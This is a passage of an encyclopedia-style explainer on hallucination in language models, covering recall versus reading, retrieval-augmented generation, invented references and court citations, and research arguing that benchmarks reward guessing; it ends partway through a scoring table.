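# Hallucination and faithfulness when language models are used as sources of knowledge

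## Answers from memory, from a supplied text and from search

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them questions they once took to an encyclopedia or a search engine, such as when a treaty took effect, what a drug does or who owns a company. Many of the answers are correct, but some contain unsupported statements that read just as well as the rest. A *hallucination* is a statement presented as fact that neither a text supplied to the model nor reliable knowledge supports. A *fabrication* is a hallucination that supplies a specific detail, such as a name, a number or a reference, with no basis at all.

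A model can answer from its *parametric memory*, which is the information that training stored in its numerical weights, or from a text that a person or a search program supplies with the question. Answering from parametric memory alone is *recall*, and answering from a supplied text is *reading*. Reading reduces the number of invented facts but doesn't eliminate them, and researchers disagree about the source of the problem. Some think models should read and never be asked to rely on recall. Others attribute invented facts to guessing, which they think better training can remove. Still others point to the errors that models make even when they are given the right text.

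### What next-word training leaves behind

Training begins with an enormous quantity of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The model is a fixed arrangement of calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, also known as parameters. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In symbols, a model assigns to a text $w_1, \dots, w_N$ the probability

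$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

and training lowers $-\log p$ over the whole collection. Truth doesn't appear anywhere in that formula. A false sentence in the training text pulls on the weights just as a true one does.

A trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after the words "The dog barked at the" (an example from Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). To produce an answer, a separate rule uses the probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the rule draws at random according to the probabilities, the same question can get different answers on different runs, although the weights haven't changed.

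Facts get into the weights because they help with prediction. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process by training a small model on artificial biographies, which gave each imaginary person a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They tested the model with sentence patterns it had not seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence. The model first learned general statistics, such as how often each city appears as a birthplace. Progress then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before the model began to link particular people to particular attributes. As it learned these facts about individuals, it also began to hallucinate, making overconfident predictions about people who weren't in its training data.

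A model's weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is less than 700 megabytes for the largest model trained in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters. Training therefore works as lossy compression, and the loss is uneven. Lemley and Cooper got Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, but a model is unlikely to retain the details of a small firm that appears on only two web pages.

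The weights also contain no record of where a fact came from. In an ordinary computer file, one can identify the bits that hold a given sentence. Lemley and Cooper stress that this generally isn't possible with a language model, and that the companies aren't hiding the answer, because the people who build the models typically don't know what the weights retain or where. Tracing a fact back to the training documents it came from is no easier, and *NanoKnow* (2026) lists it as an open research question.

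Researchers can train a model to link facts to their sources, but this takes extra work. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tried adding each document's title to the end of its text during further training. The models learned to attach titles to passages they had memorized verbatim, but rarely to facts in other wording. Adding synthetic questions that ran in both directions, from title to fact and from fact to title, raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. Ordinary training includes no such step, so a model that gives a reference from memory is predicting it as it predicts any other text.

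### Language models as knowledge bases

The idea of using a language model's weights as a store of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). A knowledge base is a database of facts, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). People normally fill one by using software to extract these facts from documents. Petroni and colleagues instead gave language models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___".

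The best model tested was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and is very small by present standards. Its first answer was right for 32.3% of facts in the largest test set, close to the score of a conventional system that had help in matching names. Accuracy varied widely with the type of fact. For relations with one answer per subject and one subject per answer, such as "capital of", BERT-large reached 74.5%. For dates of birth it reached 1.4%, which is worse than giving the same year every time. Its wrong answers were mostly of the right type, so they gave a reader no sign of the error. For example, it placed the birth of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti in Rome (he was born in Florence) and credited the Java development kit to IBM when the answer was Oracle.

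The term "extraction" is confusing because it is short for two different tasks. *Knowledge extraction* means getting facts out of a model's weights by asking it questions; *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes it as discovering what information the weights contain. *Document extraction* means pulling facts out of a document, such as the dates in a contract. A claim that a model is good at extraction means little unless the reader knows which task is meant.

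Researchers have since extracted knowledge from models on a larger scale. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge base of 100 million facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write whole encyclopedias from memory, starting with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links that each article produced. They then split a sample of articles into single claims and checked those against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample from GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient to judge the other 30.5%. The supported share was 94.0% one link away from the starting article and 56.0% six links away.

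Saeed and Razniewski interpret this as knowledge of obscure subjects that outside sources don't cover, though they acknowledge it could equally be plausible hallucination. The low share of refuted claims doesn't settle the question, because refuting a claim requires a source on the subject, and obscure subjects often have none.

### The context, and what reading involves

The *context* is everything a model is given when it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, and any supplied text. The model predicts each token of its answer from both the context and its weights. For every token in the context, it stores sets of numbers known as keys and values, which it uses when computing each later token. This is how a date on page three of a document can be the main influence on the date the model predicts in its answer. Processing the document doesn't change the weights, so the model can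 no longer use the document once it leaves the context.

Giving a model a document doesn't switch off its parametric memory, because the same weights do all the computing. It can be impossible to tell from the output which source the model used. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document in its context is relevant or about melting snow. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user then asks the model where its answer came from. The experiment took runs in which four models had given the expected reply ("context" or "knowledge") and altered the stored keys and values after the answer, before asking about the source. Removing or replacing the document never changed the reply. Transplanting the stored state of the original question and answer from a run with a different kind of document changed it every time.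 The reply therefore depends on information stored during answering, not on rereading the document. The experiment used simple facts and one-sentence documents, and it leaves open whether such replies are reliable in general.

### One question, asked in different ways

Suppose an imaginary maker of pressure gauges in Hull, England, called Marrick Gauges, began in 1974, and someone wants to know the year it began.

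A search engine compares the query with an index of pages and lists the matches. The top result may be about a different Marrick or give the wrong year, or the search may find nothing useful. But the pages exist independently of the question, so the user can open one, see who published it and when, and compare it with another.

In recall, the model answers "1982" without a document or search. Its training text may have mentioned Marrick twice, or never, in which case the model has produced a year typical of small engineering firms. It could also decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. The answer alone gives the user no evidence to check. Asking again may help a little, because a year that changes between runs has weak support in the weights, but the model can also repeat the same wrong year. If the user asks for a source, the model produces a title from the same memory.

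To get an answer from a supplied text, the user pastes in a trade-magazine profile of the firm and asks again what year it was founded. The model may return the year in the article, or it may pick out the wrong date, such as the year the firm moved to new premises. If the article doesn't give a founding year, the model may supply one from memory without indicating that it has done so. The article itself may also be wrong. The user can at least check the answer against the text, which takes seconds with a one-page profile and much longer with a 300-page filing.

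Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is search followed by reading. A program searches a collection, puts the passages it finds into the context, and has the model answer from them. A chatbot that searches the web does the same with the web as its collection. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a retriever to score how well each passage $z$ fits a question $x$. A language model then computed the probability of an answer $y$ given the question and a passage. In the simpler of their two versions, the system weighted these probabilities by the retriever's scores and added them up over the best five or ten passages:

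$$p(y \mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,z).$$

Systems today more often put all the passages into the context of a ready-made model at once. On a standard set of questions, the 2020 system got 44.5% exactly right, against 34.5% for a far larger model answering from memory. The 2020 system also drew on memory, and was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy from a passage, but it is less welcome to a user who wants to know what the passages contain.

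RAG can fail on a question about Marrick at either step. The search may fetch a profile of the wrong firm, and the model may then accurately report that firm's founding year. Or the search may fetch the right profile, and the model may misread it or add claims that aren't in it.

### Faithful and factual

A statement is *faithful* if the supplied text supports it and *factual* if it is true of the world, and it can be either without the other. Suppose the profile of Marrick wrongly gives 1978 as the founding year, correctly gives 1985 as the year of the move to Hull, and omits the size of the workforce, which is 60. An answer that gives 1978 for the founding is faithful but not factual, one that gives 1985 for the move is both, and one that gives 60 for the workforce is factual but not faithful.

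| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The article supports it** | Faithful and factual: "Marrick moved to Hull in 1985." | Faithful, not factual: "Marrick dates from 1978." |
| **The article does not support it** | Factual, not faithful: "Hull is a port." | Neither: "Marrick employs 400 people." |

Only the claim about 400 employees is a hallucination. The date 1978 is wrong, but the model copied it correctly from the magazine. The remark about the port is true and probably harmless, but adding facts that aren't in the source does damage in a summary of a witness statement, where the reader needs to know only what the witness said. It can be hard to decide whether a text supports a statement, and the methods for measuring this also make errors.

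Unfaithful statements come in two kinds, and the older research on summarizing named them. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used *intrinsic* for hallucinations that misrepresent material in the source and *extrinsic* for those that add material from outside it. One of their articles concerned the contest for mayor of London and mentioned Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" was intrinsic. Another dated the election to 2016, which was true but not in the article, and that was extrinsic. (Maynez and colleagues counted any unsupported material as hallucination, true or not.)

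Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four then-current systems. Even the best system hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, mostly by adding information not in the article, and over 90% of the additions were false. These rates are now only of historical interest, but a more lasting result is that 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries also contained hallucinations by the same test. Most of these were again additions, which the researchers presumed to be true. People who know a subject often add information when they summarize a text, so Maynez and colleagues held that additions are acceptable if they are correct and improve the summary.

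*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms differently. A hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data or input, while factuality is correctness against an outside authority. If every page about Marrick in the training data had the wrong year, a model that answered "1978" from memory would be making a factual error but not hallucinating. The distinction is useful in practice because a model with outdated knowledge needs new information, while one that departs from its training data needs a different remedy. It is hard to apply, though, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues assumed that it included Wikipedia and drew their factual questions from there.

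*HalluLens* also keeps the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" but redefines them. "Extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data, and "intrinsic" covers anything the input contradicts or fails to support. The "2016" in the London summary would therefore change from extrinsic to intrinsic. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" under the old and new definitions aren't comparable.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disagreements to unstated choices. In their example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count this as a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what it treats as the truth,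 what part of that the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The answer "1974" is an error if the magazine profile is the authority on Marrick, but correct if the company register is.

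## The view that models should read rather than remember

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began using it as a search engine, and some who understood how it worked advised against this. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) argued that a model is too small to keep every exact fact from its training text, yet can produce a convincing answer to any question. He therefore advised users to supply the facts: "Want them to work with specific facts? Paste those into the language model". On this view, a chatbot works on words as a calculator works on numbers. It is good at summarizing an essay or answering a question from given paragraphs, but it is the wrong tool for finding out when Marrick Gauges began if the user supplies nothing about the firm.

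Willison qualifies his argument in the same post. Two early chatbots with search, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, had both added invented material to answers that should have come entirely from their search results. The comparison with a calculator is also loose. Andy Baio pointed out that a calculator gives the same answer every time, and Anthony Bucci that it has defined uses and well-understood behavior, while people use chatbots for anything.

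Chirag Shah and Emily Bender had made a different argument a year earlier, in *Situating Search*, in response to proposals to have language models generate the information a searcher wants. A list of results lets people compare sources, check who is behind a claim and come across things they weren't looking for, and Shah and Bender argued that a single generated answer takes much of this away. That would be a loss even if every answer were correct. The problem also applies to chatbots that search. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) notes that users of language models are less likely to click a link, or even to see which sources lie behind the reply, than users who get a ranked list. So a person who follows Willison's advice and gives the model good sources can still run into this problem.

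By 2026 developers were writing the advice into their software. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) is about teaching small language models to work as search agents, which issue searches and use the results. The model that condenses the search results is told, "Do not use any information that is not present in the documents." If the documents contain nothing relevant, it has to reply that it found no helpful information.

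The case for all this advice depends on recall being unreliable for reasons that go back to training.

### Rare facts

A fact that the training text repeats thousands of times, such as Paris being the capital of France, leaves a strong link in the weights. Two mentions of Marrick's founding year leave a weak one, which the general pattern for small engineering firms can easily outweigh. (Statistical theory even gives a lower bound on errors of this kind.)

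*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. This held across several sets of questions and for models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper reports evidence that the relation is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to reach competitive accuracy on questions with little support in the training text. Giving the models retrieved documents made them less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in that text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, similarly found that bigger models mainly got better at recalling popular facts.

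Those models are now several generations old, but later studies of the references models give have found the same pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reviews some of these studies. In one, GPT-4o invented 6% of the references it gave on major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In another, which tested four models, the rate of invented references exceeded 80% for prompts about lower-income countries.

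Naser asked ten models, without search, for references in four fields. Some requests were for "recent and influential" work and others for "seminal and foundational" work, because Naser reasoned that recent papers appear less often in training text. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work. The gap was 19.1 percentage points overall and ranged from 12 points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. This is a problem for people writing literature reviews, since recent papers are the ones they are least likely to know already.

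### Facts in the weights that a question doesn't reach

A model can also hold a fact in its weights and still fail to give it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with artificial biographies of the kind that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, with one attribute per sentence. They trained a small model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

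The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It had learned how to answer questions, because it was almost perfect on questions about the people whose questions were in its training data. It had also stored the facts about everyone else, because it could complete their biographies word for word. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times failed in the same way.

Varying the training text raised accuracy. It reached 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. Shuffling the same six sentences five times, without rewording, alone brought accuracy to 70%.

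To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifier could predict the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the facts before it, as if by the rule "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, and therefore works at Meta". A question supplies only the person's name, so the model has none of those facts to work from. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict almost every attribute before any had appeared, which means that the model had attached them to the name.

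This makes the frequency results look worse in one respect, because a fact can appear often without being varied, as when fifty websites copy the same company profile. The study also found that a model answered better about people with only one biography when other people in the training data had several varied ones, so plentiful writing about famous people may help a model with obscure ones. Mixing questions and answers into the main training, instead of adding them afterwards, brought accuracy to 86.6% even when each person had only one biography.

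The models were tiny and the biographies were formulaic. Still, Zucchet and colleagues, who used the same kind of data in 2025, also treat varied wording as crucial to learning a fact rather than just memorizing a text. They cite earlier evidence that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large models do.

### The reversal curse

The order in which a text states a fact also matters. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Training on this sentence makes the description more probable after the name. Answering "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" requires the name to be probable after the description, which next-word training on that sentence doesn't directly produce.

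Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities, each worded 30 ways but always in the same order. The table gives the largest model's accuracy.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one when given the description. The 30 wordings didn't help because they all put the name first.

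Berglund and colleagues then tested facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. This part of the evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving information about individuals. However, Llama models without such training were also better at naming the parent than the child.

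The failure disappears when the fact is in the context, which is the most useful finding for the view that models should read. A model given "A is B" as text can easily infer that B is A, so the failure must come from how it learned the fact.

Later work suggests that the reversal curse isn't inevitable. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and similar units intact, which greatly improved its answers to reversed questions. They also explained that adding more text alone doesn't solve the problem because most names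 come up rarely even in trillions of tokens, so some facts will always appear in only one direction.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models like BERT, which are trained to fill a gap using the words on both sides, mostly couldn't answer questions about the biographies in their training text, however varied that text was. Two-directional training was still an open subject in April 2026, when *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examined it again.

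### Why an invented reference looks right

A scholarly reference is an exact combination of authors, title, journal, year and page numbers. A particular combination may appear only a few times in the training text, but the format appears millions of times, as do the names of leading researchers and the phrases typical of titles in a field. A model therefore learns what a reference on a topic looks like much better than it learns which references exist.

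In early tests, models invented many of their references. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023), Guido Zuccon and colleagues asked ChatGPT specialist questions and told it to give references. About half of the answers were at least partly correct, but only 14% of the references existed. This gap is unsurprising, since the weights keep no record of sources. In another study from that period, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 had entirely invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented references combined a real author with a title that didn't exist, which would have made them more convincing to a reader who recognized the name.

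Naser's experiment is more recent, though most of the ten models it tested were small and better ones now exist. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models weren't always better, since the older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate of 48.8%. These figures are probably too high, because Naser counted a reference as real only if it closely matched a database entry. A model with web search rechecked samples and found that 8 of 75 "invented" references were real, as were 71 of 75 near matches that Naser had not counted as real.

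Naser also found that repetition is a fairly good sign that a reference exists. A work was real 95.6% of the time when at least three models gave it, and 88.9% of the time when one model gave it at least twice in repeated runs. Many invented titles would fit the same request, so models are less likely to produce the same one twice. The models gave no formal references in 3,030 responses to questions that didn't ask for them. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. That is true in a narrow sense, but a model that gives no references can still get its facts wrong.

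People have been putting references invented by language models into their papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess, because some real references also fail to match any database, for reasons such as bad formatting. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. Across the four collections, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025.

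The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, which suggests that authors were accepting a few of a model's suggestions without checking, and that few papers had mostly fake references. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Models seem to attach names that appear often in their training text to work those people never did. Journals caught few of the errors. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

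### Invented cases in court

Legal citations have the same weakness, and in court an opponent usually has a reason to look them up. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

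Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive and linked to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of similar cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It therefore includes only what judges noticed and wrote about, and many fake citations will be missing from it.

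The total has grown quickly. It was 712 in late December 2025, and about 90% of those decisions were from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by November 23. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

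But the number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds some decisions late. The database grew by 1,622 cases between late December and late November, but only 1,390 of them are from those quarters, so more than 200 must be older decisions. The recent quarters will probably gain some cases too.

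Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The court figures don't show whether the decline came from tools that look up each case before citing it or from models that have learned not to make up cases. The first would support the view that models should read, and the second would support the view that better training can stop models from making up cases.

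### What a model has to know in order to search

The main objection to the advice is that a model needs a good deal of knowledge stored in its weights to follow it. To answer the question about Marrick Gauges, the model first has to recognize that it should search. It then has to write a query, and *Web search in Latin America* notes that language models often turn one question into several searches. It helps to know that a company register records when firms began, and that Hull's full name is Kingston upon Hull. If the search finds a page that says "trading since 1974, incorporated 1979", the model also has to know the difference between trading and incorporation.

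Nobody can apply the instruction in *Search, Do not Guess* literally, because a model that used no information from outside the documents couldn't understand them. The instruction makes sense only as a ban on adding facts about the subject. The model can still use what it knows about language and the world in general.

This weakens the objection, because the knowledge a search requires is mostly the kind that models learn well. The meaning of "incorporated" appears in the training text thousands of times, in varied wording and in both directions. The search is needed for facts that appear far less often, such as the founding year of one small firm. *Search, Do not Guess* assumes this division holds, since small models can store the fewest facts and would make very poor search agents if searching took as much memory as answering.

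Searching is harder when the query itself depends on something obscure. Someone injured on an international flight may need to search for the treaty that governs such claims, and a person or model that has never heard of the treaty will look in the wrong place. But a poor search can still turn up a page that mentions the treaty, and the next search can use it, whereas a model relying on recall has no similar way to recover.

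The objection is also right that a model can't look up everything. A page of ordinary prose contains dozens of claims, and each search takes time and may return the wrong passage. Mallen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the system searches only when the question is about something unpopular enough that recall is likely to fail. The weak point is the decision to search. If a model assigns a high probability to a wrong year for Marrick, there is no internal signal to trigger a search, so this view depends heavily on whether models can detect gaps and errors in their recall.

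Giving a model access to search doesn't guarantee it will use what it finds, either. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references began their steepest rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They suggest this may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations from live web content. They can't tell which tools people used, and growing use of chatbots without search might also explain the rise. But if their suggestion is right, adding search increased the number of invented references in print, perhaps because people trusted the output more.

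For references, at least, the model doesn't need to judge when to search, because software can check every one. Zhao and colleagues' program matched 95.1% of references on its first pass, which only compared titles with two open databases.

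## The view that fabrication is guessing and can be trained away

A program that checks references doesn't reduce the number the model fabricates. Other researchers want to change the model itself so that it answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech made the best-known case for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because developers reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 (volume 653).

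"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

### Generating a statement and judging one

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and the result is a *base model*. *Post-training* then adjusts the base model to follow instructions and, among other things, to make fewer errors. The first half of the argument is about base models.

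Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains no false statements. They compare generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates well can also be used to judge validity well, so where judging is hard, the model must also make errors when generating.

Every plausible statement belongs either to a set $V$ of valid statements or to a set $E$ of errors. Half the statements in the judge's test come from the same source as the training text, and so are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from $E$. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

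The judge can go wrong by accepting errors. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so if the judge accepts 5% of all the errors, the accepted errors make up at least 5% of what the model generates.

The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose it rejects 20% of the valid half. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, then the judge would also reject about 20% of the model's own output. Each valid statement in that 20% has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so few of the rejected statements can be valid and the rest must be errors.

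Each half of the test counts for half of the judge's error rate, so adding the two contributions gives twice that rate:

$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{judging error rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The first correction, $|V|/|E|$, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, $\delta$, is the difference between the shares of the training text and of the model's output that the judge would accept. It measures one kind of *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. (A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%.) Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements.

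### Birthdays that appear once

Telling right answers from wrong ones is easier when there is a rule to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no rule, so if the training text never gives someone's birthday, a model can't learn from it which of the 365 dates is right.

A statistical method that Alan Turing devised can use the training text to estimate how often this happens. It uses the facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model.

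For an unknown birthday, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge therefore fails on 20% of the valid half of the test, which is 10% of the whole test. Doubling that 10% gives a generation error rate of about 20%.

The errors concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The birthdays it saw once only help to estimate how common those people are, and the model may remember all of those birthdays correctly.

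The exact bound subtracts some further terms. With a share $s$ of facts seen once and $N$ training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

$$s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is also about half a point with a billion examples, but nearly 12 points with a million. So 20% becomes about 19% in the first case and less than 8% in the second, before subtracting $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than $s$, so the bound can't be raised much.

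The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer with one way to write it, that the answers are random and independent of each other, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Real facts are less random, so a model that has learned what Marrick Gauges makes can at least guess the right half-century for its founding. But real training text contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate.

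An earlier theorem covered models that produce text without being asked a question and cannot reply "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that such a model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus a term for miscalibration and some smaller terms. Despite the title, they warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it at the expense of calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before one stage of post-training and less so afterwards. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the 2023 bound also needs an extra assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen statements. Without it, the error term grows with the number of training documents until the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination.

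The theorems also don't explain invented references very well. Kalai and Vempala expected most publications to appear several times in the training text, because other papers, CVs and indexes list them. Few references would then appear only once, so the theorems would give no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity may be another cause. Kalai and colleagues also allow for this, because a model can judge badly even when its training text contains the necessary information. DeepSeek-V3, for example, repeatedly failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted them correctly.

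### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, so the second half of the argument is about why hallucinations persist after it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that has probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. To maximize its score, it should therefore always answer, even when it is guessing a birthday at random and has one chance in 365 of being right.

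Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular *benchmarks*, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of them, including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but even its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

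OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

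OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence developers, who choose training methods and models that score well. The survey shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much developers' choices depend on benchmark scores, and OpenAI did release the model with the lower accuracy.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and tell the model the rule. Each question comes with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is

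$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average $0.6 - 0.4\times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain. One that is 90% sure would average $0.9 - 0.1\times 3 = 0.6$ and should answer.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 90% sure |
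|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
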